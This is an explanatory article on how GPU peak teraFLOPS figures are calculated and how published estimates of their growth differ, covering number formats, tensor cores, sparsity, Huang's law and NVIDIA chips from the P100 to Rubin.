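# Growth in GPU Peak Throughput and What It Means for Forecasts of AI Progress

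## What a peak teraFLOPS figure says and how it is computed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Chip makers developed GPUs in the 1980s and 1990s to draw images on screens, and most AI systems now run on their descendants. Each new generation has a higher peak throughput, which is the number of arithmetic operations the chip could perform per second if all its arithmetic units worked on every tick of its clock. The usual unit is the teraFLOPS, a trillion operations per second. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists 125 teraFLOPS for NVIDIA's V100, introduced in 2017, and 2,250 for the B200, from NVIDIA's 2024 generation.

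Forecasters extend this growth to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have some years ahead. A single chip has half a dozen or more peak figures, so comparing two chips means little unless both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. Most of the discussion concerns NVIDIA, which has over 90 per cent of data-centre GPU sales according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, has become a common reference point for other chips.

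### GPUs and matrix multiplication

An ordinary central processor has a few fast, versatile cores and suits work in which each step depends on the one before. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of slower cores side by side, so it is better for work that splits into many independent pieces. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, these cores sit in groups called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which share a cache and a large off-chip memory. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) quotes a description of a modern machine-learning GPU as "a bunch of compute cores that specialize in matmul" attached to fast memory. "Matmul" is matrix multiplication, and GPUs specialise in it because of how neural networks are built.

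A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To get each output number, the computer multiplies every input by a weight (a number the network has learned) and adds up the products. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, which form a rectangular grid, or matrix. Developers usually send many examples through a layer together. With 512 examples, the inputs form a second matrix, and the computer multiplies the two matrices. This takes 512 × 1,024 × 4,096 multiply-and-add steps, about 2.1 billion, and each output can be computed independently of the others.

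NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers among those built on matrix multiplication. Networks also contain steps that treat each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, but these involve far less arithmetic.

Training sets the model's weights. The computer runs examples forward through the layers and measures the error in the output. It then works backward to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights slightly. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, since each layer requires one matrix product to work out the changes to its weights and another to pass the error back to the layer before it. Developers repeat this cycle over very large amounts of data. Inference uses the finished model. The weights stay fixed and only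 the forward pass runs, though a language model has to run it again for each new piece of text it produces.

### An amount of work and a rate of work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or multiplication of numbers that need not be whole. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations performed per second. Specification sheets write the speed as "FLOPS", which also looks like the plural of FLOP, so readers often have to tell from context which one a writer means.

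The layer described above needs about 4.3 billion FLOP, counting each multiply-and-add as two. The H100's most quoted peak is 989 teraFLOPS, and at that speed the layer would take 4.3 microseconds. The same calculation works for a whole training run. A model whose training compute (the total number of operations) is 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 320 years to train on one H100, or about twelve days on 10,000 of them, running at peak speed throughout. Real programs fall well short of the peak, so training takes longer in practice.

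### The formula, worked for the H100

Peak throughput is a product of three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

All three come from the chip's design, and nobody has to run a program to obtain the result.

The standard arithmetic circuit performs a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once at the end, in one instruction. By convention this counts as two operations, so NVIDIA's 2015 manual for the Nsight programming tools defines the peak for 32-bit numbers (FP32) as the number of cores times the clock rate times two. A program that only does additions can therefore reach at most half the peak.

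At the H100's launch NVIDIA (2022) described the SXM version, which mounts on boards of four or eight GPUs, as having 132 SMs with 128 FP32 cores each, or 16,896 cores. (The full design has 144 SMs, but only the 132 in the product count.) A "core" here is a single arithmetic circuit and not an independent processor like the cores of a laptop. With a clock of 1.98 GHz, or 1.98 billion cycles per second, the sum is:

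16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion ≈ 66.9 trillion FLOP/s

NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 67 teraFLOPS, while the company's preliminary figure at launch was 60. Two weeks after launch, TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* reported the rise to 67 and a clock of at least 1,982 MHz, up from the 1,775 MHz reported earlier. Both pairs of numbers fit the formula. The peak rose by about a ninth with the same number of cores because NVIDIA settled on a faster clock.

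The figure of 989 teraFLOPS belongs to different circuits on the same chip. Since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have included tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers instead of single pairs. A tensor core of the first generation multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one cycle. Each of the 16 results requires four multiply-adds, which makes 64 per cycle. An H100 tensor core performs 512 per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the chip has 528 of them. *Peak FLOPS*, a technical reference page, works out the rest:

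528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s

This calculation uses the H100's maximum clock for tensor cores, 1.83 GHz, rather than its faster 1.98 GHz clock. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that GPUs of the H100's generation, called Hopper, have a separate maximum clock for tensor cores in nearly all formats. Using the faster clock would give 1,071 teraFLOPS, which is 8 per cent too high.

Tensor cores get much of their speed from doing more per instruction, so the chip spends less of its area and energy on fetching instructions and moving numbers. However, they handle only work in the form of matrix blocks. The general cores handle other work, such as adding two lists of numbers element by element. A buyer cannot add the peak figures for the two kinds of core to get a higher peak for the chip.

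### One chip, many peaks

One of the calculations above used 32-bit numbers and the other used 16-bit numbers, and the choice of format changes the result a great deal. Computers store non-whole numbers in a version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the rest for the mantissa, which sets the precision. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits and can distinguish over eight million values between 1 and 2. FP16 has ten, enough for 1,024 values. The H100 introduced two 8-bit formats. The more precise one has three mantissa bits, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. The other uses one of those bits for the exponent instead, which gives it a wider range. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 and less precision than FP16, while TF32 is a shortened version of FP32 for tensor cores.

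Such coarse numbers are unsuitable for many scientific simulations, but neural networks tolerate them much better. Dongarra and colleagues report that developers can train models with a mixture of 8-, 16- and 32-bit arithmetic without losing accuracy. Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. On tensor cores, halving the number of bits usually doubles peak throughput.

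The table gives the H100 SXM's peaks in teraFLOPS. The last column refers to sparse matrices, in which many of the entries are zero.

| Format and circuits | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, general cores | 34 | – |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | – |
| FP32, general cores | 67 | – |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 989 |
| FP16, general cores | 134 | – |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 |
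| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The largest figure is more than a hundred times the smallest, though all of them describe the same chip. The two FP16 rows also help distinguish the effect of shorter numbers from that of specialised circuits, which people often conflate. Going from FP32 to FP16 on the general cores doubles the peak, from 67 to 134 teraFLOPS. Moving the FP16 arithmetic to the tensor cores multiplies it by another 7.4. Most of the fifteenfold gap between the H100's FP32 and FP16 headline figures therefore comes from the tensor cores' specialised circuits.

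Figures in different rows can move in opposite directions from one generation to the next. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. In the comparison by Dongarra and colleagues, the FP16 peak on tensor cores rises from 989 teraFLOPS on the H200 to 2,250 on its successor, the B200, while the peak on the general cores falls from 134 to 80. A growth rate for "GPU performance" therefore has a definite meaning only if the row is specified.

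The sparse column needs the most care because its figures count operations that the chip skips. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero in matrices that follow the 2:4 pattern, where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip then finishes in half the time, so NVIDIA doubles the quoted figure, but *Peak FLOPS* points out that the GPU does no more arithmetic per second than before. Ordinary matrices do not follow the pattern, so a developer who wants the speed-up first has to force half the weights to zero without spoiling the model.

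For most tensor formats, NVIDIA's product page gives only the sparse figure, marked with an asterisk. The 989 teraFLOPS it lists for TF32 is a sparse figure, but it equals the dense figure for FP16, so the two are easy to confuse. In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA credits a board of eight H100s with over 32 petaFLOPS (32,000 teraFLOPS) of deep-learning performance, using sparse FP8. The same eight chips have a dense FP16 peak of about 7.9 petaFLOPS. The difference is fourfold because using FP8 instead of FP16 doubles the figure, and counting the zeros doubles it again.

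### Clock rates, versions and dies

A GPU raises its clock speed when temperature and power allow and lowers it when the chip reaches its power limit. NVIDIA calculates its peaks at the boost clock, the fastest rate in the specification, which a chip under heavy load may not be able to hold. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, the boost clock is 1,410 MHz. *Peak FLOPS* gives 1,305 MHz as the rate the chip could sustain at its power limit when running Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers. The A100's dense FP16 peak is 312 teraFLOPS at the boost clock, and the same formula gives 289 teraFLOPS at 1,305 MHz.

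Some suppliers used an even lower clock. The supercomputer maker HPE/Cray, for example, used to calculate its machines' peaks from the base clock, 1,095 MHz for the A100, which would lower the FP16 figure to 242 teraFLOPS. A supplier may prefer a lower peak because measured speed is then a larger share of it, which makes the machine appear more efficient. Anyone comparing published efficiency figures therefore needs to check which clock was used to calculate the peak.

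Product names can also be ambiguous, because NVIDIA has sold several chips under the name H100. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, has 114 SMs instead of 132 and half the rated power. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, shows that the card's dense FP16 peak of 756 teraFLOPS corresponds to a tensor clock of 1,620 MHz, again below the board's general maximum of 1,755 MHz. A third version, the NVL, has a peak of about 835 teraFLOPS. If a record lists a chip only as "H100", its peak is therefore uncertain by almost a quarter.

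What counts as one GPU has also become less obvious. A die is a single piece of silicon, and manufacturing equipment limits how large it can be. With the Blackwell generation of 2024, which includes the B200, NVIDIA began to join two large dies in one package with a fast link between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat such a package as one GPU, which makes sense for a buyer who can only get the two dies together. Counted this way, the B200's dense FP16 peak is 2.3 times the H200's, but its peak per die is 14 per cent higher, at 1,125 teraFLOPS against 989. For the newest chips, the team also had to derive single-GPU figures from those of NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards, because the company now publishes less detail.

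### Other entries on the specification sheet

Three other figures matter for AI work. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. For the H100 SXM, it is 3.35 trillion. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast GPUs that share a task can exchange data directly, which is up to 900 billion bytes per second over the H100's NVLink connections. Rated power, or thermal design power, is the power use that a chip's cooling is designed to handle, up to 700 watts for the H100 SXM.

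Total Processing Performance (TPP) is an attempt to compress the table of peaks into one number. US export rules use it to describe how powerful a chip is. TPP is the dense peak in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the format in bits. For the H100 in two formats:

FP16: 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

FP8: 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,830

The answers agree because halving the format's length exactly doubles the peak. TPP therefore removes the gain a manufacturer gets from quoting a shorter format. It does not remove the difference between kinds of circuit. For example, the H100's general cores have a TPP of only about 2,140 in FP32. The agreement between formats also depends on the chip's design. On NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, the peak more than triples between FP8 and the 4-bit format FP4, from about 4,500 to 14,000 teraFLOPS, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its TPP is therefore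 36,000 in FP8 but 56,000 in FP4.

### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Researchers describe the growth of these figures either as a percentage per year or as the time a peak takes to double. If a quantity grows by a fraction g every year, it is (1 + g)ᵀ times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the dense FP16 peak of NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU grew by 68.7 per cent a year. The doubling time is then 0.693 ÷ 0.523, or about 1.3 years. The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 1.0 years here, because it works only for slow growth.

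A doubling time of T years can also be converted to an annual growth rate, g = 2^(1/T) − 1. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey of 47 machine-learning chips by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that FP32 peaks doubled every 2.3 years, which is growth of 35 per cent a year. This rate leaves out the move to tensor cores and shorter formats. Over a decade, 35 per cent annual growth multiplies a peak by about 20, and 68.7 per cent multiplies it by almost 190.

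## Growth rates estimated from specification sheets

The growth rates of 35 and 68.7 per cent both come from published peak figures, many of them for the same chips. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from whether general cores and tensor cores are put in one series. The choice of chips and the treatment of sparsity explain smaller parts of the gap, and errors in the data explain very little of it.

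### Fitting a line to the logarithms

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year traces an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore take the logarithm of each chip's peak and find the straight line that passes closest to the points:

ln(peak) = a + b × release year

The line is usually fitted by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b gives a yearly growth rate of e^b − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ b. Del Sozzo and colleagues applied this method to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. For dense FP16 they find growth of 62.3 per cent a year, which corresponds to a slope of 0.484 and a doubling time of 1.43 years.

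A change that multiplies every peak by the same factor moves the whole line up or down and leaves the slope alone. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, recorded base clocks instead of boost clocks for 1,929 GPUs. Their peaks are lower than those on specification sheets, but a growth rate fitted to them would differ only if the gap between the two clocks had widened or narrowed over the years. (They published no such rate. Their closest result is that peak throughput per watt doubled every three to four years.)

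A line fitted to a hundred chips depends much less on any one chip than a comparison of two chips does. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compared the GeForce 8800 GT, a $349 graphics card from 2007 with a peak of 0.3 teraFLOPS, with the RTX 4060, a $299 card from 2024 with a peak of 15.1. The peak rose fiftyfold in 17 years, and they give the growth rate as 23 per cent a year. That is the continuously compounded rate (the slope b), equivalent to annual growth of 26 per cent, or a doubling every three years. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the 23 per cent as an average over a large set of GPUs, but the calculation uses only these two cards. Because the cards had similar prices, the comparison is closer to a measure of growth in what a fixed budget buys than of how fast the best chips improve.

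### The published estimates

For each chip and format, Del Sozzo and colleagues used the highest peak that any of the chip's circuits could reach. Their FP16 series therefore switches from general cores to tensor cores in 2017, and their FP32 series does so in 2020. The FP32 peaks grew by 51.4 per cent a year. The 68.7 per cent figure comes from a separate fit to 18 chips, roughly the best one from each year. The team chose these by averaging each chip's FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks, and considered only models with a known launch price.

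The doubling time of 2.3 years in Epoch AI's 2023 survey is based on the 45 of its 47 chips that had an FP32 figure. All were commonly used in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. To test how much the estimate depended on the particular chips, Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from the data and fitted a line to each. The middle 90 per cent of the resulting doubling times lay between 2.1 and 2.6 years. The survey treated tensor cores separately and gave no growth rate for them, because only seven or eight chips had figures in each tensor format.

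The organisation has since enlarged the data. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reports growth of 36 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, again excluding the gains from tensor cores. *There’s a new law going on*, in a history of claims about GPU progress, quotes another version of this estimate as 32 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

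The table sets these results side by side. "Pooled" means that the series moves to tensor cores when they become available.

| Source | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 18 best in year | FP16, pooled, dense | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All 102 | FP16, pooled, dense | 62.3% | 1.4 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All 102 | FP16, pooled, sparse | 73% | 1.3 years |
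| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All 102 | FP32, pooled, dense | 51.4% | 1.7 years |
| Rahman | Machine-learning chips | FP16, tensor cores apart | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 45 machine-learning chips | FP32, tensor cores apart | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Baily and colleagues | 2 GeForce cards | FP32, general cores | 26% | 3.0 years |

The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. *Sorting with GPUs* (2017), a survey of sorting methods, reproduces a 2011 chart by Keckler and colleagues showing single-precision (FP32) performance growing by about 45 per cent a year. Tensor cores did not exist then, so general cores alone must have improved faster in those years than Epoch AI finds for 2010 to 2023.

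### How much the choice of chips matters

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Epoch AI to the sample. Epoch AI's data set now has over 180 accelerators, including Google's tensor processing units and AMD's GPUs. It covers chips that developers used to train notable models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and other chips clearly built for machine learning. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this selection gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use.

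Their own sample has a milder form of the same problem. It counts each model once, regardless of sales, so five versions of the K20, a chip from NVIDIA's 2012 generation, carry more weight than the best-selling model of any year. Neither group weights chips by number sold, so the growth rate of the hardware developers bought could differ from both groups' estimates.

Still, the class of chip seems to affect the growth rate only slightly. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the FP32 peaks of 1,948 general GPUs, most of which had no role in machine-learning research, using a dataset built on that of Sun and colleagues. These GPUs had lower peaks than the machine-learning chips but nearly the same growth rate. Within NVIDIA's data-centre range, restricting the fit from all chips to the best of each year raises the FP16 growth rate by about six percentage points, much less than the 26-point gap between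 36 and 62 per cent.

The choice of manufacturer can matter more. In 2017 the FP16 peak of NVIDIA's V100 was 5.1 times that of AMD's best data-centre GPU, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AMD added matrix units in 2020, three years after NVIDIA, and by 2025 its best chip was 12 per cent ahead of NVIDIA's. Between 2017 and 2025 AMD's peak rose about a hundredfold and NVIDIA's 18-fold. AMD largely caught up by adding matrix units, so its faster growth is weak evidence of how quickly either company will improve from now on.

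### General and tensor cores in one series

The case for pooling is that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip, so a designer can cut back one to make room for the other, as NVIDIA has done. The H100 had a peak of 67 teraFLOPS in FP64, but in 2025 the company gave its B300 so few FP64 units that AMD's best chip is 63 times faster in that format. General cores have also improved little recently. Their FP32 peak rose by about a fifth in three years, from 67 teraFLOPS on the H100 in 2022 to the roughly 80 that Epoch AI lists for Blackwell Ultra, the B300's generation. The dense FP16 peak of the tensor cores more than doubled over the same period, so tracking only general cores would make progress appear to have almost stopped.

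Epoch AI treats the move to tensor cores as a gain on top of the trend. On average, chips in its survey were about eight times faster in FP16 on tensor cores than in FP32 on general cores, and about 13 times faster with 8-bit integers. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of growth at the survey's rate. Developers get this gain only once, when they switch from FP32 on general cores to FP16 on tensor cores.

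Two chips from Del Sozzo's sample show how much depends on this decision. NVIDIA's C870 of 2007 had a peak of 0.35 teraFLOPS in FP32. The general cores of the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, reach 80 teraFLOPS, which implies growth of 35 per cent a year over 18 years. The B300's dense FP16 peak is half its FP8 figure, or about 2,250 teraFLOPS, and using that peak instead gives 63 per cent a year. The first rate almost exactly matches Epoch AI's and the second matches Del Sozzo's, although both compare the same two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The choice of endpoints can mislead. Stopping at the H100 in 2022 gives 42 per cent a year for the general cores, but that is still 20 points below the pooled rate.

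The pooled FP16 series also includes FP32 peaks, which Del Sozzo and colleagues use for NVIDIA chips released before 2016 because those chips had no FP16 hardware. The series therefore moves from 32-bit numbers on general cores to 16-bit numbers on general cores in 2016, then to tensor cores in 2017. The team reports that these two changes together raised the peak by roughly a factor of ten.

A jump of this kind affects a fitted line more than one might expect. Suppose that peaks grew by 36 per cent a year for 18 years, with chips spread evenly over the period, and that a single tenfold jump occurred halfway through. For a jump by a factor J in the middle of a period of T years, the least-squares slope rises by 1.5 × ln J ÷ T. Here the slope goes from 0.307 to

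0.307 + 1.5 × 2.303 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.499

which is growth of 65 per cent a year. In this invented series growth was 36 per cent at every moment except one, yet the fitted rate is close to what Del Sozzo's team found for the real chips.

The quality of the fit would not reveal the jump. In the invented example, R², the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, would be 0.95. In the real data it is 0.91 for all 102 chips and 0.98 for the best of each year. Values this high are compatible with steady growth and also with slower growth interrupted by a large step.

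The years after the jump are a better guide to whether growth itself has become faster. From the V100 in 2017 to the B200 in 2024, the dense FP16 peak of the tensor cores rose from 125 to 2,250 teraFLOPS, or 51 per cent a year, which lies between the two published rates. Part of this increase came from joining two dies in one package. Per die, the peak rose from 125 to 1,125 teraFLOPS, or 37 per cent a year. Because the series is short, the rate also depends on the end year. The B300 brought no increase in dense FP16 in 2025, and including that year lowers the V100–B200 rate from 51 to about 44 per cent.

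The choice of what to count as one GPU can distort such comparisons further. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists FP16 throughput of 1,000 teraFLOPS for the H100 and 5,000 for the GB200, which it labels a GPU. The GB200 contains two GPUs, each with two dies, so the apparent fivefold gain in two years is a 2.5-fold gain per GPU.

Del Sozzo and colleagues anticipate the objection about the years before 2016, and reply that the older chips emulated 16-bit arithmetic in software on their 32-bit circuits, so FP16 users would have had the FP32 peak. They add that their method does not assume formats will keep getting shorter. Their reply is convincing as a description of the past, since a developer who wanted 16-bit arithmetic in 2014 was limited to the FP32 speed, while a developer in 2018 had tensor cores. But the fitted rate still contains the one-off step, which is a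 problem for anyone who wants to extend the line. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not recommend extending it either. They doubt that growth will continue at the rates they report, because they expect several of its sources to give diminishing returns.

Sparsity is another one-time increase, which doubled quoted peak throughput from 2020 onwards. Counting it raises the estimated FP16 growth rate from 62 to 73 per cent a year. Spreading one doubling evenly over 18 years would add only about six percentage points. The fitted increase is larger because the doubling comes late in the period, which makes the fitted line steeper.

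Growth rates for fixed formats can instead understate growth. Before co-authoring Epoch AI's 2023 survey, Marius Hobbhahn worked on a study of 470 GPUs that measured growth in FP32. The results led him to believe that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, and that most AI progress came from spending more money. He later wrote that FP32 was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it ignores tensor cores and shorter formats. He came to think that effective growth was probably faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

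The pooled rate better describes past growth in the throughput AI developers could use, provided that they switched formats when the hardware allowed it. A forecaster of future growth has to start from something closer to the rate within one format and state separately any further jump they expect.

### Flagship graphics cards

Gaming cards provide a check on the trend for general cores. The table shows the top card at launch from each of NVIDIA's last six GeForce generations. Each FP32 peak is calculated from the card's core count and boost clock.

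| Card | Year | FP32 cores | Boost clock (GHz) | Peak (teraFLOPS) | Gain over the previous card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 2014 | 2,048 | 1.22 | 5.0 | – |
| GTX 1080 | 2016 | 2,560 | 1.73 | 8.9 | 1.8× |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 4,352 | 1.55 | 13.4 | 1.5× |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 10,496 | 1.70 | 35.6 | 2.6× |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 16,384 | 2.52 | 82.6 | 2.3× |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 21,760 | 2.41 | 104.8 | 1.3× |

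Peak throughput rose 21-fold in a little over ten years, or about 34 per cent a year. This is close to Epoch AI's rate for FP32 but faster than the 26 per cent a year that Baily and colleagues estimated. Their newer card, the RTX 4060, belongs to the same generation as the RTX 4090 but has less than a fifth of its peak throughput.

The largest gain came with the RTX 3090, the first flagship of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and much of it reflects a change in core design. In the previous generation, Turing, each streaming multiprocessor (SM) had 64 circuits for FP32 arithmetic and 64 for whole-number arithmetic. In the Ampere gaming chips, NVIDIA made the second set able to handle either kind, and so counted 128 FP32 cores per SM. A program that does only floating-point arithmetic can use all 128. Games also use whole-number arithmetic, for example to work out where data sits in memory, and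 on Ampere those instructions occupy circuits that are counted as FP32 cores on the specification sheet.

A stretch of game code with 192 floating-point and 64 integer instructions takes a Turing SM three clock cycles, because the floating-point work fills 64 circuits three times while the integer work runs alongside. An Ampere SM can spread all 256 instructions over 128 circuits, which takes two cycles. It is therefore 1.5 times as fast on this mixture, although its FP32 peak per cycle has doubled. Memory and other parts of the chip also limit frame rates, so they rose by much less than the 2.6-fold gain in the table.

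Leaving out Ampere's doubling would reduce the ten-year growth rate from 34 to about 26 per cent. That correction is too large, because some programs do get the full doubling. Still, the example shows that a peak figure can change meaning even when the format and the type of core keep the same names.

### Huang's law

The highest growth rates cited for GPUs come from NVIDIA. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a company conference that GPUs had become 25 times faster at molecular-dynamics simulations in five years, whereas Moore's law would have given a tenfold increase. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* soon named this Huang's law. Huang's figure for Moore's law was generous, because doubling every two years gives a factor of only 5.7 in five years. As *There’s a new law going on* points out, Moore's law also concerns the number of components on a chip and makes no prediction about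 performance.

Versions of the law differ in the task they measure and the growth rate they give. The 25-fold gain, for a scientific application, is 90 per cent a year. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020 for a class of AI calculations, which is about 115 per cent a year. In 2023 NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a thousandfold gain in AI inference on a single GPU. If this covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, it is 87 per cent a year.

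Huang's presentation at the Computex trade show in 2024 went further. It began with the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOPS in FP16, and ended with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity. The ratio is 1,053, or about 138 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this rests on only five GPUs and that the numbers at the end have a quarter as many bits as those at the start. Taking the changes of counting out one at a time gives:

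| What the comparison includes | Gain, 2016–2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse FP4 against dense FP16 | 1,053× | 138% |
| The same without sparsity (÷ 2) | 526× | 119% |
| Also without shorter numbers (÷ 4) | 132× | 84% |

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) made part of this correction at the time, dividing by four to account for the shorter number format and arriving at a gain of 263 times. That figure still includes the doubling from sparsity, so it is twice the gain between dense peaks in one format.

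The remaining 84 per cent a year is higher than any rate in Del Sozzo's data because the comparison starts with the P100, the last of NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPUs without tensor cores. A year later the V100 reached 125 teraFLOPS, 6.6 times the P100's throughput. Starting with the V100 instead lowers the growth rate to 53 per cent a year, a 20-fold gain over seven years to the 2,500 teraFLOPS that remain after the two corrections.

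Dally's own account of his thousandfold gain leads to a still lower rate. According to Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Dally divided the gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (smaller transistors) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

Removing the factors for number formats and sparsity leaves a gain of about 31-fold, or 37 per cent a year over eleven years. The correction for formats is much larger here than in the Computex comparison, although the numbers became about four times shorter in both. Dividing by four assumes that speed rises in proportion to the fall in length. Dally attributes a 16-fold gain to the change, and a circuit that multiplies numbers a quarter as long does need less than a quarter of the area. A forecaster who accepts his estimate should expect progress within a fixed format to be considerably slower than 84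 per cent a year.

Some critics doubted from the start that the law would last. In 2020 Joel Hruska argued in *ExtremeTech* that it could not exist independently of Moore's law and that manufacturers were still making the easy improvements. He proposed waiting until 2030 to decide whether the law was real. Steve Roddy of the chip designer Arm thought it could stop holding within a decade. *There’s a new law going on* defends a weaker version, in which machine-learning hardware improves faster than Moore's law would suggest but at a declining rate.

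Shorter formats can contribute only a little more growth, since a four-bit number can be halved only twice before one bit is left. For now, they can still raise the headline figure when other peaks don't change. The B300's FP4 peak is 14,000 teraFLOPS, compared with about 10,000 for each GPU on the GB200. Huang's way of counting therefore shows substantial progress in 2025, while the dense FP16 series shows none.

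## What produced the gains and how long each source can last

The fitted growth rates reflect both one-time steps, such as the move to tensor cores, and changes that have continued for decades but face physical limits, such as fitting more transistors on a chip. How long growth can last depends on how much each change contributed and how much more it can contribute.

The table lists peak throughput, in dense teraFLOPS, for NVIDIA's leading data-centre chips from the P100 to Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Most of the Blackwell and Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specification pages, and most of the A100 and H100 figures match those in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) charted peaks of 21.2 teraFLOPS for the P100 and 125 teraFLOPS for the V100.

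| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Dies | Rated power (watts) | FP16 peak | Shortest floating-point format and its peak | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 1 | 300 | 21.2 | FP16: 21.2 | 0.7 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 1 | 300 | 125 | FP16: 125 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 1 | 400 | 312 | FP16: 312 | 1.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 1 | 700 | 989 | FP8: 1,979 | 3.35 |
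| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,250 | FP4: 9,000 | 8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 208 | 2 | 1,400 | 2,250 | FP4: 13,500 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 2 | – | 4,000 | FP4: 35,000 | 22 |

The 1,400 watts listed for the B300 is the maximum for the version in NVIDIA's rack-sized systems. That version has a slightly higher FP4 peak of 15,000 teraFLOPS. NVIDIA lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second on its page for eight-GPU boards, where the figures are marked as preliminary, but as 19.2 on its page for the Vera Rubin rack. Neither page gives a rated power for the chip, but the rack page describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That works out at 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of processors, networking and cooling.

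### Dividing up the growth

From the P100 to the V100, peak FP16 throughput rose 5.9-fold. The transistor count rose only 38 per cent and rated power stayed the same, so throughput per transistor rose about 4.3-fold. Nearly all of that gain came from tensor cores.

From the V100 to Rubin, the FP16 peak rose another 32-fold, or 47 per cent a year. The transistor count rose 16-fold, so throughput per transistor doubled. All of that doubling came between the A100 and the H100, when the FP16 peak per billion transistors rose from 5.8 to 12.4 teraFLOPS. Throughput per transistor has not risen since, and Rubin's figure is 11.9. Between 2022 and 2026, the dense FP16 peak of NVIDIA's best chip grew 4.0-fold and its transistor count grew 4.2-fold, so all of the recent growth in this format corresponds to more transistors.

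NVIDIA got those transistors by using smaller ones and, from Blackwell onwards, by putting two dies in each package. Shrinking the transistors raised the number on each die from 80 billion on the H100 to 168 billion on Rubin. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) identifies Rubin's process as N3P, a 3-nanometre process from the chip manufacturer TSMC.

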